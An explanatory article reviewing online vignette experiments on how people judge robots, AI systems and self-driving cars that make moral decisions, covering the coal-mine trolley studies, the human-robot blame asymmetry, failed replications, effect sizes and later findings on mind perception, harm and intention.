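# Online vignette studies of moral judgments about robot and AI decisions

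## What is a vignette study of machine morality, and how is one run?

In an online vignette study of machine morality, people read or watch a short story about a robot, an AI system or a self-driving car that makes a moral choice, then answer fixed questions about it, such as whether the choice was wrong and who deserves the blame. Psychologists and computer scientists have run these experiments since the mid-2010s, many of them about life and death. The largest, the Moral Machine, gathered about 40 million answers. The answers don't necessarily predict how people will respond to real machines, and it doesn't automatically follow that they should guide the values engineers build into AI systems, though people often assume both.

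A vignette is the story that participants judge. *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) defines a vignette experiment as a set of systematically varied descriptions used to draw out beliefs, attitudes or intended behaviour. The variation makes the study an experiment rather than an opinion poll that asks one question about one story. If two comparable groups get versions that differ in a single detail, the gap between their answers measures the effect of that detail. The format hardly matters, and the paper lists text, short videos, audio clips made to sound like radio news, and sketched maps. The number of versions grows quickly as more features are varied. In their own study of what Austrians consider fair pay, Steiner and colleagues varied five features of a fictional employee (gender, education, experience, industry and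 parental leave), which produced 162 different employees, far too many for one person to judge.

Many machine-morality vignettes are sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which harming one person would save several. They are modeled on the trolley problem. *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, a study of road-accident dilemmas, describes the basic version, in which a trolley is heading for five people and someone could divert it to a side track, where it would kill one worker. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, can justify diverting it, while deontologists, who start from rights and duties, may forbid it because the worker was not otherwise involved. In the machine version, a robot controls the switch instead of a person.

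### The coal-mine story as a participant meets it

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. Bertram Malle is a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz is a computer scientist at Tufts. Their follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, prints the story and the questions in full, so we can go through its first experiment as a participant would have seen it.

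The participant takes the study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for small payments. This one pays 50 cents. The participant first reads that a short story about a tough decision is coming and that questions will follow. The story then appears next to a drawing, one paragraph at a time, and the participant clicks to move on.

Some participants read about a repairman who is checking the control system for the trains that carry miners in a coal mine. Others read instead about an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" or an advanced AI that watches through surveillance cameras. The agent notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its path, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the agent switches it to a side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will kill a miner working there, who is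 wearing a headset against the noise of his power tool. In the last paragraph, half the participants read that the agent switched the train, and half read that it did not.

The participant then answers the question "Is it morally wrong that the robot switched the train onto the side rail?" by clicking "Morally wrong" or "Not morally wrong", and types the reason in a text box. The story appears again, and the participant moves a slider between "None at all" and "The most blame possible" to show how much blame the agent deserves, then explains why in another text box. Next, the participant gives four ratings, on trust, reliance in a dangerous task, intelligence, and how well co-workers like the agent. The study ends with two multiple-choice questions about details of the plot and a few about age, gender and native language.

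The two plot questions are attention checks. Malle and Scheutz report that 3.8% of their 633 participants failed both and another 24.6% failed one. Each question had three options, so someone clicking at random would fail both about 44% of the time. By that estimate, fewer than one in ten participants were clicking at random, but a fair number were skimming.

### Who sees which version, and who takes part

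The researchers in the coal-mine study varied four things: the agent (a human, an AI, or one of two robots that shared the same text but had different drawings), the decision, the wording of the dilemma, and the number of pictures. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 32 resulting combinations, with roughly 20 people in each. No participant knew that other versions existed.

Random assignment of this kind lets researchers draw conclusions about causes. People differ in age, temper, politics and how many robot films they have seen, and chance spreads those differences across the groups. If the groups are large enough and still answer differently, the most likely reason is the detail the researchers changed. Methodologists call this internal validity, and it depends on changing only the intended detail. Steiner and colleagues admit they noticed too late that each fictional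 surname in their study always went with the same occupation, and that two of the names, Weber and Schmidt, suggest a weaver and a smith. They think the harm was negligible, but slips like this are easy to make when a study replaces "repairman" with "robot", because the new word brings many other associations with it.

In a between-participants design, each person sees one version of the vignette. In a within-participants design, each person judges several versions, which requires fewer people and lets researchers compare the same person's answers across versions. Many studies combine the two. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of robots that refuse unsafe orders, every participant read all ten scenarios but saw only one of three robot responses to each, chosen at random. *The New Social Image* (2026), a video vignette study of AI in office meetings, showed every participant both more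 and less competent AI, but had some judge themselves and others judge a colleague.

Whether each respondent sees one version of a vignette or several affects the answers. Steiner and colleagues showed each respondent only male or only female employees because a respondent who saw both could have guessed the purpose and given the politically correct answer. Similarly, someone who judges a repairman and then a robot in the same coal mine will see that the study is comparing them, and may instead start answering whether humans and machines ought to meet the same standard.

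Random assignment is also easy to confuse with random sampling, which is a way of choosing who takes part in the study. Researchers find online participants in roughly three ways.

- **Paid task sites** such as Mechanical Turk are quick and cheap. Malle and Scheutz say these samples represent the general population better than the usual students do, though they also list their reliance on this single source as a limitation.
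- **Survey panels** are pools of people whom a polling company can select to match a country's population. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, cite representative samples of the German population and of US drivers.
- **Open websites** take whoever turns up. The Moral Machine worked this way, so its participants selected themselves.

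Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues recruited participants offline for *Moral psychology of sex robots*. They put up a sign in the lobby of a Helsinki library, waited for volunteers, and paid them three euros each to read a story in a cubicle while pink noise played in their headphones.

A random sample of Austrians lets a researcher generalise to Austrians. Steiner and colleagues point out that it does not justify conclusions about other stories, questions or settings. External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained, and no sample size, not even 40 million, is enough to establish it.

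### Three questions that sound alike

Studies of machine morality put at least three different questions to people, and readers (and headlines) regularly swap one for another.

A vignette study can ask participants to choose in advance what a machine should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* describes its website as a multilingual "serious game" for collecting data on what citizens want. Participants see two possible crashes and choose which one a self-driving car should bring about. The choice is forced, with no button for "treat them equally" or "neither".

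*How do you judge what it did?* Here the machine has already acted, and the participant evaluates the act or the agent, as in the coal mine story. The story need not contain a dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues distinguish machines that have to solve moral dilemmas from machines that make harmful mistakes, such as a medical AI that gets a diagnosis wrong. The medical AI clearly should have made the correct diagnosis, so the open question is how people react to it compared with a doctor who makes the same error.

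In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked directly whether a machine should make such decisions at all. In their first study, they paid participants 20 cents to read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for that driver or program to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether someone should forbid it from deciding. The text described no crash or specific choice for participants to evaluate. The researchers excluded 23 people who could not say afterwards who would make the decisions.

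The answers to these questions can differ. A person can consistently think that the train should go onto the side rail, blame the robot very little for sending it there, and still not want robots in charge of trains. Something like this happened in later studies by Bigman and Gray, where participants were told that the machine's decision had turned out well but still found it less appropriate for a machine to decide than for a human. So "people accept robots that sacrifice one to save four" could accurately describe answers to the second question but not the third.

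### Permissible, wrong, to blame, responsible

Within the second question there are further distinctions, and the vocabulary is less tidy than it looks.

Permissibility and wrongness both concern the act. Permissibility is about whether the agent was allowed to do it, and wrongness is about whether doing it was morally wrong. Malle and colleagues use "permissibility" for judgments about the agent's behaviour, but Bigman and Gray use it for a scale that measures whether a given kind of agent may make the decision in the first place. Anyone comparing the two papers has to check the wording of the items.

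Malle and Scheutz treat wrongness as mainly a judgment of actions and blame as a judgment of agents. The two judgments can differ even when the agent is human. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because somebody else mislabelled the bottle has done something harmful but may deserve no blame.

Responsibility is broader, and people can divide it among several parties. When a partly automated car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, a participant may hold both responsible, and may add the manufacturer if the questionnaire lists it. Judgments about punishment go a step further, from what someone deserves to what anyone should do about it. Bonnefon and colleagues note that being angry at a machine or punishing it looks bizarre from a rational point of view, since neither means anything to the machine, but that people still seem to have the whole range of reactions.

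Some participants refuse to treat a machine as something that can do wrong or deserve blame, which is called premise rejection. They write in the text box that it is only a machine, or that its programmers are responsible, and often set the blame slider to zero. Participants who considered the robot's decision and found it blameless also choose zero, so the two responses count the same in the average despite their different meanings. Malle and Scheutz therefore collect written explanations, have pairs of coders classify them, and report results both with and without the people who rejected the premise.

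### Why researchers use stories

Researchers use vignettes because nobody may stage a real coal-mine accident. Malle and Scheutz write that live experiments "are not feasible" for decisions this serious, although they are for smaller moral matters, such as a robot that cheats. It is also easy to change only a robot's appearance in a drawing, but very hard with live robots, because laboratories own different models that differ in many ways at once.

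Many of the machines in these studies do not exist, or did not when the studies began. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) see this as an advantage because of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that society can steer a technology most easily while it is new, before anyone knows what it will do. Experiments on imagined technology might supply some of that knowledge early. Rahwan and his co-authors helped create the Moral Machine, so they are defending their own line of work, but they are frank about its weaknesses.

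Online studies can also be inexpensive. The 633 participants in the coal-mine study earned 50 cents each, about $317 in total. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of studies on whom a robot should rescue, comprises eight experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey of around 19,000. Samples this large are sometimes necessary. *The Moral Machine experiment* explains that combining a dozen preferences about whom to spare produces millions of possible scenarios, and that its researchers also wanted to compare countries.

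A drawback of vignettes is that participants have to imagine the machine. Rahwan and colleagues warn that the more a story leaves open, the more people fill in for themselves, some of them from science fiction, and Malle and Scheutz wonder whether readers picture their robot as a benign R2D2 or a ruthless HAL. Researchers can leave less to the imagination by using pictures, virtual reality or a live study, though each step up costs more and reaches fewer people. In a live study, the participant shares a room with a working or remotely operated robot. These studies often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that the participant believes is autonomous. Rahwan and colleagues describe robot "bosses" that blinked and moved their necks by themselves while experimenters, watching through cameras, controlled their decisions.

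### What it could mean to predict responses to real machines

Koverola and colleagues concede that reactions to a story may not match reactions in life. They defend vignettes because the answers reveal how people see themselves, and that self-image shapes public opinion. This defence is sensible, but it is more modest than a claim that vignettes are predictive, which can mean three quite different things.

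Saying that a vignette finding holds in real encounters can mean three things. The first is that the average pattern is the same, so if readers blame a robot more than a human for some act, people who witness the act in person do too, on average. The second is that individuals rank the same way, so the people who judge the robot most harshly in the story also judge it most harshly in person. The third is that behaviour matches stated judgments, so people who say they would not trust a self-driving car refuse to ride in one.

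A vignette study can match the average gap in blame between robots and humans in real situations without identifying who judges robots most harshly, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose four people each say how much more blame a robot deserves than a human, and after reading a story they answer 0, 10, 20 and 30 points. In a real situation, the same people, in the same order, answer 30, 20, 10 and 0. The average gap is 15 points both times, but the ranking is reversed, so the person who seemed harshest in the story is the most lenient in the real situation. If they had instead answered 0, 2, 4 and 6 in the real situation, the ranking would have stayed the same, but the average gap would have fallen to 3 points.

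The distinction affects what a study can test. In the coal-mine design, each person judges one agent once, so a comparison with a separate live experiment could only check the average pattern. To check the ranking, researchers need to test the same people twice. To check behaviour, they need to observe a consequential choice, which is a decision that the person believes will have real effects on someone. A rating is a stated judgment, which is what a person says about a described case with nothing at stake. The two can differ, since someone can set the slider at 90 for a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian and still take one home that night because it is raining.

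Even a clear mismatch between people's answers and their later reactions would not show what caused it. Rahwan and colleagues name three threats to studies of future technology: participants may fail to imagine how they would react, the machine may turn out to be unlike the one in the story, and society may have changed by the time it arrives. They recall that surveys twenty years ago asked people how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that enhanced their minds. Nanotechnology developed in other directions, so nobody can tell whether the respondents predicted their own reactions accurately. Self-driving cars did arrive, with fully driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024, so researchers can now compare earlier answers about them with people's actual reactions.

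## Is a robot blamed differently from a human for the same life-and-death choice?

On average, people blame robots and humans modestly differently for the same choice, though in some versions of the story they don't. When one person must die for several others to live, people tend to blame a human more for intervening than for doing nothing. For a robot, this gap is smaller and sometimes reverses. Researchers call this the human-robot asymmetry, and most of the evidence for it comes from one research group's studies using a story set in a coal mine.

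In 2015, Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments in which they asked a total of 316 participants about permissibility, wrongness and blame. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human too, but they blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

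The subtitle of that paper says that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots, but later studies have given this claim little support, and less than they have given the difference in blame. A norm judgment concerns what an agent may or should do, regardless of what it then does. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed one of the 2015 experiments in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and found that 73.5% of participants thought a robot could permissibly switch the train, against 65.4% for a human. With 127 participants, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time (p = .36). They also mention later American replications, unpublished at the time, in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

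### Two subtractions

The coal-mine study described in the previous section is the first of three experiments that Malle and Scheutz published in 2016. Under its neutral wording, in which the agent decides whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", participants gave the human an average of 47.9 points of blame for acting and 27.8 for not acting. They gave the mechanical-looking robot 24.0 for acting and 31.4 for not acting.

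The asymmetry is the extra blame the human received for acting rather than not acting, minus the same difference for the robot. The human received 20.1 points more for acting (47.9 minus 27.8) and the robot received 7.4 points less (24.0 minus 31.4), so the asymmetry is 27.5 points (20.1 minus -7.4). Subtracting within each agent first removes any general tendency to blame robots less or more than humans. If everyone gave robots ten points less than humans whatever they did, the asymmetry would be zero.

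The 27.5-point gap is based on only about 160 of the 633 participants, because the others read about an AI or a humanoid robot, or got a different wording. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, is roughly 6 to 49 points, so the experiment is compatible with anything from a slight difference to a very large one.

Blame is also an odd measure of what people want. Participants in this experiment blamed the repairman more when he diverted the train, but they also rated him more intelligent and more trustworthy. A high blame score therefore probably doesn't mean that people would rather he had stood back.

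### A failed replication, then a borderline success

Malle and Scheutz ran the story again with 941 new participants, changing little except the drawings. This time people blamed the human 18.1 points more for acting than for not acting, and the mechanical robot 13.4 points more. The asymmetry of 4.7 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers write that the robot's scores "inexplicably" followed the human pattern. They call the experiment a failure to replicate and describe it in full.

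Their third experiment, with 423 participants, used only the neutral wording and changed the act from switching the train to opening a chute, which would drop a heavy cart onto the tracks and slow the train. Among people who read only the text, the human received 53.0 points for acting and 22.3 for not acting, while the robot received 26.4 either way, an asymmetry of 30.7 points. Among people who also saw a drawing, the asymmetry was 22.8 points for the mechanical robot.

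For the text-only comparison, the paper reports F(1,175) = 3.55 and p = .031, but an ordinary F test with those values gives a p of about .06. The published figure is half that, which is what a one-sided test gives because it only counts differences in the predicted direction. Researchers can defend a one-sided test when they are trying to repeat an earlier finding, but the p = .08 that the paper reports for the comparison with drawings is two-sided. If both comparisons were tested the same way, they would either both pass the conventional .05 threshold or both miss it. Malle and Scheutz count two successes in three experiments, while a stricter reader would count one success, one failure and one near miss.

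### Small changes that remove it

The asymmetry in the first experiment disappears when "switch the train onto the side rail" is replaced with "direct the train toward the single miner", even though the deaths and the agent's knowledge of them are the same. Malle and Scheutz included this wording because earlier studies in their laboratory had shown that drawing attention to the victim could eliminate the effect. This sensitivity to wording is still a serious limit on the finding, because a newspaper describing a real accident could use either phrase.

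A drawing can have a similar effect. Participants who saw a drawing of a humanoid robot beside the same text blamed it 10.3 points more for acting than for not acting, which resembles the human pattern. Malle and Scheutz conclude that only mechanical-looking robots produce the human–robot asymmetry. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because a significant result for one robot and a non-significant result for another do not show that people treat the two differently. The direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = .11).

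A University of Helsinki study, summarised in Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, found another effect of looking human. Participants read dilemmas like the trolley problem in which the decision was made by a human, a plain robot, or one of two humanoid robots, one more lifelike than the other. They judged the humanoid robots' decisions less ethical than the same decisions by a human or the plain robot.

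Hristova and Grinberg (2016), in *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, found something closer to leniency. Their humanoid robot, Keido, lives in 2050 and thinks and feels exactly as people do, but is made of inorganic material. Participants rated Keido's blame at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.1 for a human and 3.2 for an automated control system, though the difference between Keido and the human just missed significance (p = .058). Depending on the study, then, a human-like robot may attract the same pattern of blame as a person, harsher judgments or milder ones, so I don't think manufacturers have good grounds here for choosing how a robot should look.

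Labeling the agent an "AI" also removed the asymmetry. People blamed the AI more for acting than for not acting, much as they blamed the repairman. Malle and Scheutz had no ready explanation, but they suspected that most people in 2016 had no mental picture of an AI and fell back on a general sense of right and wrong. This result needs to be replicated more than any other in the paper, because so many people now talk to an AI every day.

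The asymmetry also depends on what participants are asked. It appeared in wrongness judgments in the 2015 experiments, but not reliably in any of the three 2016 experiments. In the chute story, 24% of participants called it wrong for the mechanical robot to hold back and 18% called it wrong for it to act, compared with 20% and 25% for the human. These differences fit the asymmetry but could easily be due to chance (p = .31). Participants rarely called either decision wrong, perhaps because the dilemma gives a good reason for both, and a yes-or-no answer records less detail than a slider.

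### People who refuse to blame a machine

In the three 2016 experiments, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of participants rejected the idea of blaming the machine. Fewer (between 12% and 17%) rejected the idea of judging the machine's action as morally wrong or not, as one would expect if wrongness is mainly about the act.

Participants who reject the robot as a target of blame often set the slider to zero, which can make the whole sample look lenient toward the robot. In the first experiment, people who saw a single drawing gave the mechanical robot 27.8 points of blame overall and the human 38.7. That difference disappeared after Malle and Scheutz removed the 56 people who had rejected the robot as a target of blame.

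The asymmetry barely changes when researchers exclude them. It stayed the same in the first experiment and became slightly clearer in the other two, without reaching significance (p = .14 in the failed replication, p = .06 for the chute story with drawings). Zeros lower the robot's scores both for acting and for not acting, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the zeros' effect.

However, excluding participants who reject a machine as a target of moral judgment removes people only from the group that read about a machine. Random assignment then no longer guarantees that this group is similar to the group that read about a human.

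### The same story in Japan

Komatsu and his co-authors expected Japanese participants to be more willing than Americans to treat a robot as a moral agent, and they were. In a first experiment with 503 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 16.3% of those who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment, about half the earlier American rate. A second experiment gave the chute story to Japanese students and American Mechanical Turk workers at the same time, and the rejection rates were 18.7% in Japan and 25.1% in the United States.

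Japanese participants also applied different norms to the robot and the human. In the chute story, 50.6% would permit the robot to act, but only 39.7% would permit the human to. Americans permitted both at similar rates (54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human).

The table compares the blame results from Malle and Scheutz with those from Komatsu and colleagues. A positive number in the middle columns means more blame for acting than for not acting.

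| Experiment | Human | Robot | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, train switch, neutral wording | 20.1 | -7.4 | 27.5 |
| 2016, failed replication | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 2016, chute, text only | 30.7 | 0 | 30.7 |
| 2016, chute, with drawing | 17.7 | -5.1 | 22.8 |
| 2021, train switch, Japan | 16.3 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 2021, chute, Japan and US | 26.9 | 18.7 | 8.2 |

The asymmetry is positive in every row, which is the strongest point in its favor, but the robot column changes sign. The 2016 paper reports that people blame robots more for inaction than for action. In both 2021 experiments, people blamed the robot more for action, as they did the human, but by a smaller margin.

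The source of the gap also changed. In 2016 it came mostly from acting, for which the human received 47.9 points of blame and the robot 24.0, while the two received similar blame for not acting. In 2021 they received nearly equal blame for acting, and the robot received more for not acting (23.7 points against 14.3 in the chute story). Part of this shift may come from how the data were analysed. Komatsu and colleagues included only people who accepted the robot as a moral agent, which removed the zero ratings from those who didn't and so raised both of the robot's scores.

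The paper presents the results from the two countries as parallel, and its test found no difference between them. But the American sample alone did not blame the robot significantly more than the human for inaction. The effect was clearer among people who had said intervening was permissible and then learned that the agent had done nothing. In that group, the robot received just under 17 points more blame than the human in both countries.

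### A missile strike reverses the direction

If people simply wanted machines to sacrifice the few for the many, the asymmetry should point the same way in any dilemma. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, used a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to kill a group of terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. The commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

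In the follow-up studies, more than 80% of participants said that the agent should launch, with almost no difference among the three agents. So people again applied the same norms to each agent, but they blamed the agents differently. In the first study, which recruited 720 participants, the pilot received relatively more blame for cancelling and the machines relatively more for launching. This asymmetry was about 14 points, and it was about 19 in a second study with the AI.

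People blame a human more for the deadly intervention in the coal mine story, but more for refusing to carry out the strike in the drone story. In both stories, the decision strongly affects how much people blame the human and has less effect on how much they blame the machine. The researchers suggest that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so they excuse him for launching and condemn him for defying that chain by cancelling. When the researchers gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although that change was not statistically significant (p = .07).

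The drone studies also show how much premise rejection can vary. In the first, 29% of participants denied that the AI was a moral agent and 51% denied that the drone was, and the analysis excludes all of them. In the chute story with drawings, by contrast, people rejected the AI more often than the robots. The word "robot" or "AI" is evidently not the only thing that makes a machine seem blameworthy. When the researchers deleted most mentions of "autonomous" from the drone's description in a third study, the asymmetry was no longer significant.

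### Results from other laboratories

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) reports three experiments by researchers in Wuhan and Beijing whose results point partly the other way. In the first, 195 undergraduates read about a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" at the switch of the classic trolley problem. They blamed the AI more than the worker (44.0 points against 31.6), and whether it acted made no difference.

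A second group of 194 students read the footbridge version, in which the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone into its path. Participants blamed the agent more for pushing (53.2 points) than for refraining (38.1), and the type of agent made no difference. In a third experiment, 236 students judged both dilemmas. The extra blame for the AI was not clearly present this time, although students still found the AI's behaviour in the switch dilemma less permissible than the human's.

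These results are less of a contradiction than they seem, because the agent was an AI, and Malle and Scheutz had also found no asymmetry for an AI. The experiments were also small. Judging by the spread of the answers, the first would have missed a 14-point asymmetry about half the time. But the results do contradict any general claim that people forgive machines for utilitarian choices.

Hristova and Grinberg offer some support for that claim. Their participants rated sacrificing one worker as more right than letting five die when a robot or automated system decided, but their ratings of the two choices did not differ significantly when a human decided. Before learning the decision, however, between 70% and 75% of participants wanted the agent to act, whether it was a human, a robot or an automated system. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports a result in the opposite direction for rescue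 at sea, where people judge a robot harshly for saving two drunk people who caused the accident instead of one innocent victim, but accept either choice from a human lifeguard.

### About 14 points, perhaps

The best available estimate of the asymmetry's size comes from a chapter by Scheutz and Malle, which Komatsu and colleagues cite. Across a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants, the average effect was d = 0.25, where d is the size of an effect relative to the spread of people's answers. In the 2021 experiments, d values of 0.18 and 0.15 corresponded to 10.4 and 8.2 points on the blame slider, so 0.25 would be around 14 points. Blame ratings from people who read the same story about the same agent typically differ by more than that, with standard deviations of around 30 points.

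An effect of this size would explain why the results have been inconsistent. The first experiment of 2016 was so small that an asymmetry had to reach about 22 points to count as significant. If the true asymmetry is 14 points, an experiment of that size has only about a one in four chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate will be too high. If answers vary as much as they did in that experiment, an 80% chance of detection requires around 800 people divided among the four basic versions of the story, about five times as many as in the experiment that found the 27.5-point asymmetry.

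The average is also less independent than you would expect from a total of 3,000, because Malle and Scheutz calculated it from their own group's work and are both authors of the Japanese study. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu alone did not find the same pattern of blame, though its methods differed. The asymmetry is probably real but small for a mechanical robot in a neutrally worded coal-mine story. There is no good reason yet to expect it for an AI, a humanoid robot or a story that focuses on the victim.

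## What explains harsher or milder judgments of machines in other decisions?

Outside sacrificial dilemmas, people judge machines more harshly than humans for some decisions and more mildly for others, but often judge both about the same. No single explanation covers all of these results. The best-supported finding is that judgments depend heavily on what people think the agent knew and could do. There is also fair evidence that people prefer that humans make some decisions, such as ending life support, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

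### Too little mind

Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making moral decisions because machines seem to have too little mind. Their participants rated artificial agents as less able than a committee of humans to communicate, plan and think things through. Stuart and Kneer (2021) point out in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that these ratings helped explain why participants found it less permissible for a machine to act. The ratings alone don't establish the direction of influence, since someone who already dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate its mind lower for that reason.

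If people think machines lack a full mind, they might both refuse to let them decide and blame them less afterwards. Most parents wouldn't let a four-year-old drive, and they wouldn't hold him responsible for releasing the handbrake. So a perceived lack of mind could explain milder judgments of machines as well as harsher ones.

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, found that people judged everyday wrongdoing more mildly when machines did it. They took short stories about people behaving badly and replaced the wrongdoers with machines. A weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans, a robot referee makes bad calls to help its favourite team, and a smart home system turns up the television while its user talks about his military service. The stories cover harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of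 authority, degradation and oppression, six kinds of wrong from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types.

In their second study, 281 people each read about six stories, either all with humans or all with machines. On a five-point scale of wrongness, the humans' behaviour averaged 3.56 and the machines' 3.41. Participants called the behaviour "not morally wrong" in 21.9% of ratings for machines and 17.7% for humans. They also blamed the machines less for all six kinds of wrongdoing. These differences are small, and the wrongness gap came mainly from harm and subversion, with no gap for unfairness.

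The subversion stories suggest that something other than mind affects these judgments. Participants saw a violation of authority in 56.4% of ratings when a human was the culprit and in 20.7% when a machine was. But the two versions differ in the relationship as well as the agent. The human turns up the television while his boss is talking, and the smart home does the same to its user. It isn't obvious that a smart home owes its user any of the deference an employee owes a boss.

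*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* raises a more general objection to the idea that people are simply averse to machines making decisions. If they were, they should judge every such decision more harshly, but they do so only for some. Another of the paper's results is awkward for explanations based on how much mind people see in a machine. Before reading about any decision, the 624 participants each rated a picture of a human or one of four robots. They credited the creepiest robot with nearly as much mind as the human, yet rated it the least moral of the five.

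### Outcomes for machines, intentions for people

César Hidalgo and his co-authors compared reactions to humans and machines in more than 80 randomised experiments, published in 2021 as *How Humans Judge Machines*. They concluded that people judge machines mainly by the outcome and humans more by their intentions. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, then tested whether perceived mind explains the difference.

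In one study, researchers analysed answers from 625 people in the UK who read nine scenarios about a character called Alice. Some participants read that Alice was human, and the rest read one of four descriptions of her as a machine. In one scenario, Alice sets pay rises, and an audit finds that she consistently gives women smaller ones. In others, she plagiarises song lyrics, digs through an unmarked grave with an excavator, or swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

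The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

The HI term lets harm count for more when it is intentional. For a very harmful accident (H = 1, I = 0), the equations give a wrongness of 0.37 for a human and 0.53 for a machine. For a deliberate act that harms no one (H = 0, I = 1), they give 0.53 for the human and 0.42 for the machine. When an act is both deliberate and very harmful, the values are close, at 0.96 for the human and 0.91 for the machine. On this evidence, people judge machines more harshly than humans mainly in accidents.

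The four descriptions of the machine varied its apparent agency, meaning its ability to plan and act, and its apparent experience, meaning its ability to feel. Participants judged the unintended accident less wrong when the machine had more agency. The accident's predicted wrongness was 0.58 for a machine with little agency and 0.41 for one with a lot, close to the human's 0.37. Experience had no consistent effect. These results are better evidence than a correlation with mind ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions. They suggest that the ability to plan matters more here than the ability to feel.

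Zhang and colleagues also conclude that greater agency makes people give more weight to intention, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their final equations omit a negative term linking agency and intention because it was significant in only one of their two regressions. When the term is included, at the median level of harm, greater agency barely changes the weight of intention in one regression and reduces it in the other. Both regressions support the finding that agency makes harm count for less in typical cases.

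There are two other reasons for caution. Participants rated harm and intention themselves, and someone who thinks an act was wrong may rate it as more harmful for that reason. The simple equation explains 51% of the variation in how wrong people found the human's actions, but only 27% for the machines. If outcomes dominated judgments of machines, one would expect an equation that includes the outcome to explain more.

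### When the robot knows what the human knows

Stuart and Kneer got a different result when they controlled the agent's knowledge and the outcome themselves. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with AI "which can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Either a dry season leaves many people with serious health problems, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each participant read one of the 12 versions.

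Participants found the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company. With the other factors set aside, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for about 19% of the variation in wrongness ratings, the outcome for about 2%, and the kind of agent for about 0.1%. Knowledge also mattered about as much for the robot as for the human and the company, which does not fit well with the idea that people judge machines mainly by results.

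The blame ratings fit that idea even less well. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect and suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the damage, and so become less willing to blame a robot.

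That is plausible, but the evidence for the effect is weak. The difference between harm and no harm was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). The evidence that participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company after harm was much stronger (all p < .007), so that finding is more likely to be real.

The researchers also asked whether people literally meant that a robot "knew" something. Participants saw four statements together: that Jarvis knew it would pollute the groundwater, that it "knew" in quotation marks, that it had information, and that it was aware. If people were speaking loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot, but they didn't. However, the story had already told half of them that Jarvis knew, so their agreement may show little more than that they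 had read it carefully.

This also limits how widely the equal judgments of wrongness apply, because the story gives the robot knowledge and the ability to make its own decisions, which people often doubt that machines have. Zhang and colleagues found that people judge machines more like humans when they credit the machines with more agency, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

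Findings on discrimination are also mixed. In a 2019 experiment by Hong and Williams, which Stuart and Kneer describe, an AI or a human decided whether a prisoner could get parole. When the decision rested on racist assumptions, participants blamed both equally. Maninger and Shank cite work suggesting that discrimination by a machine offends people less because they hesitate to ascribe prejudice to it. The parole story makes the racist assumptions explicit, but real cases of algorithmic bias are usually more like an audit that finds lower pay rises for women and leaves the motive open.

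### Decisions people keep for humans

People may disapprove of particular decisions by a machine even when it has excellent information. Much of the evidence comes from Michael Laakasuo's group in Finland, starting with a story about forced medication. Participants approved about equally of a human nurse who medicated an unwilling patient and one who respected the patient's refusal. They accepted a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal. This may be because people don't want robots to override a person's autonomy.

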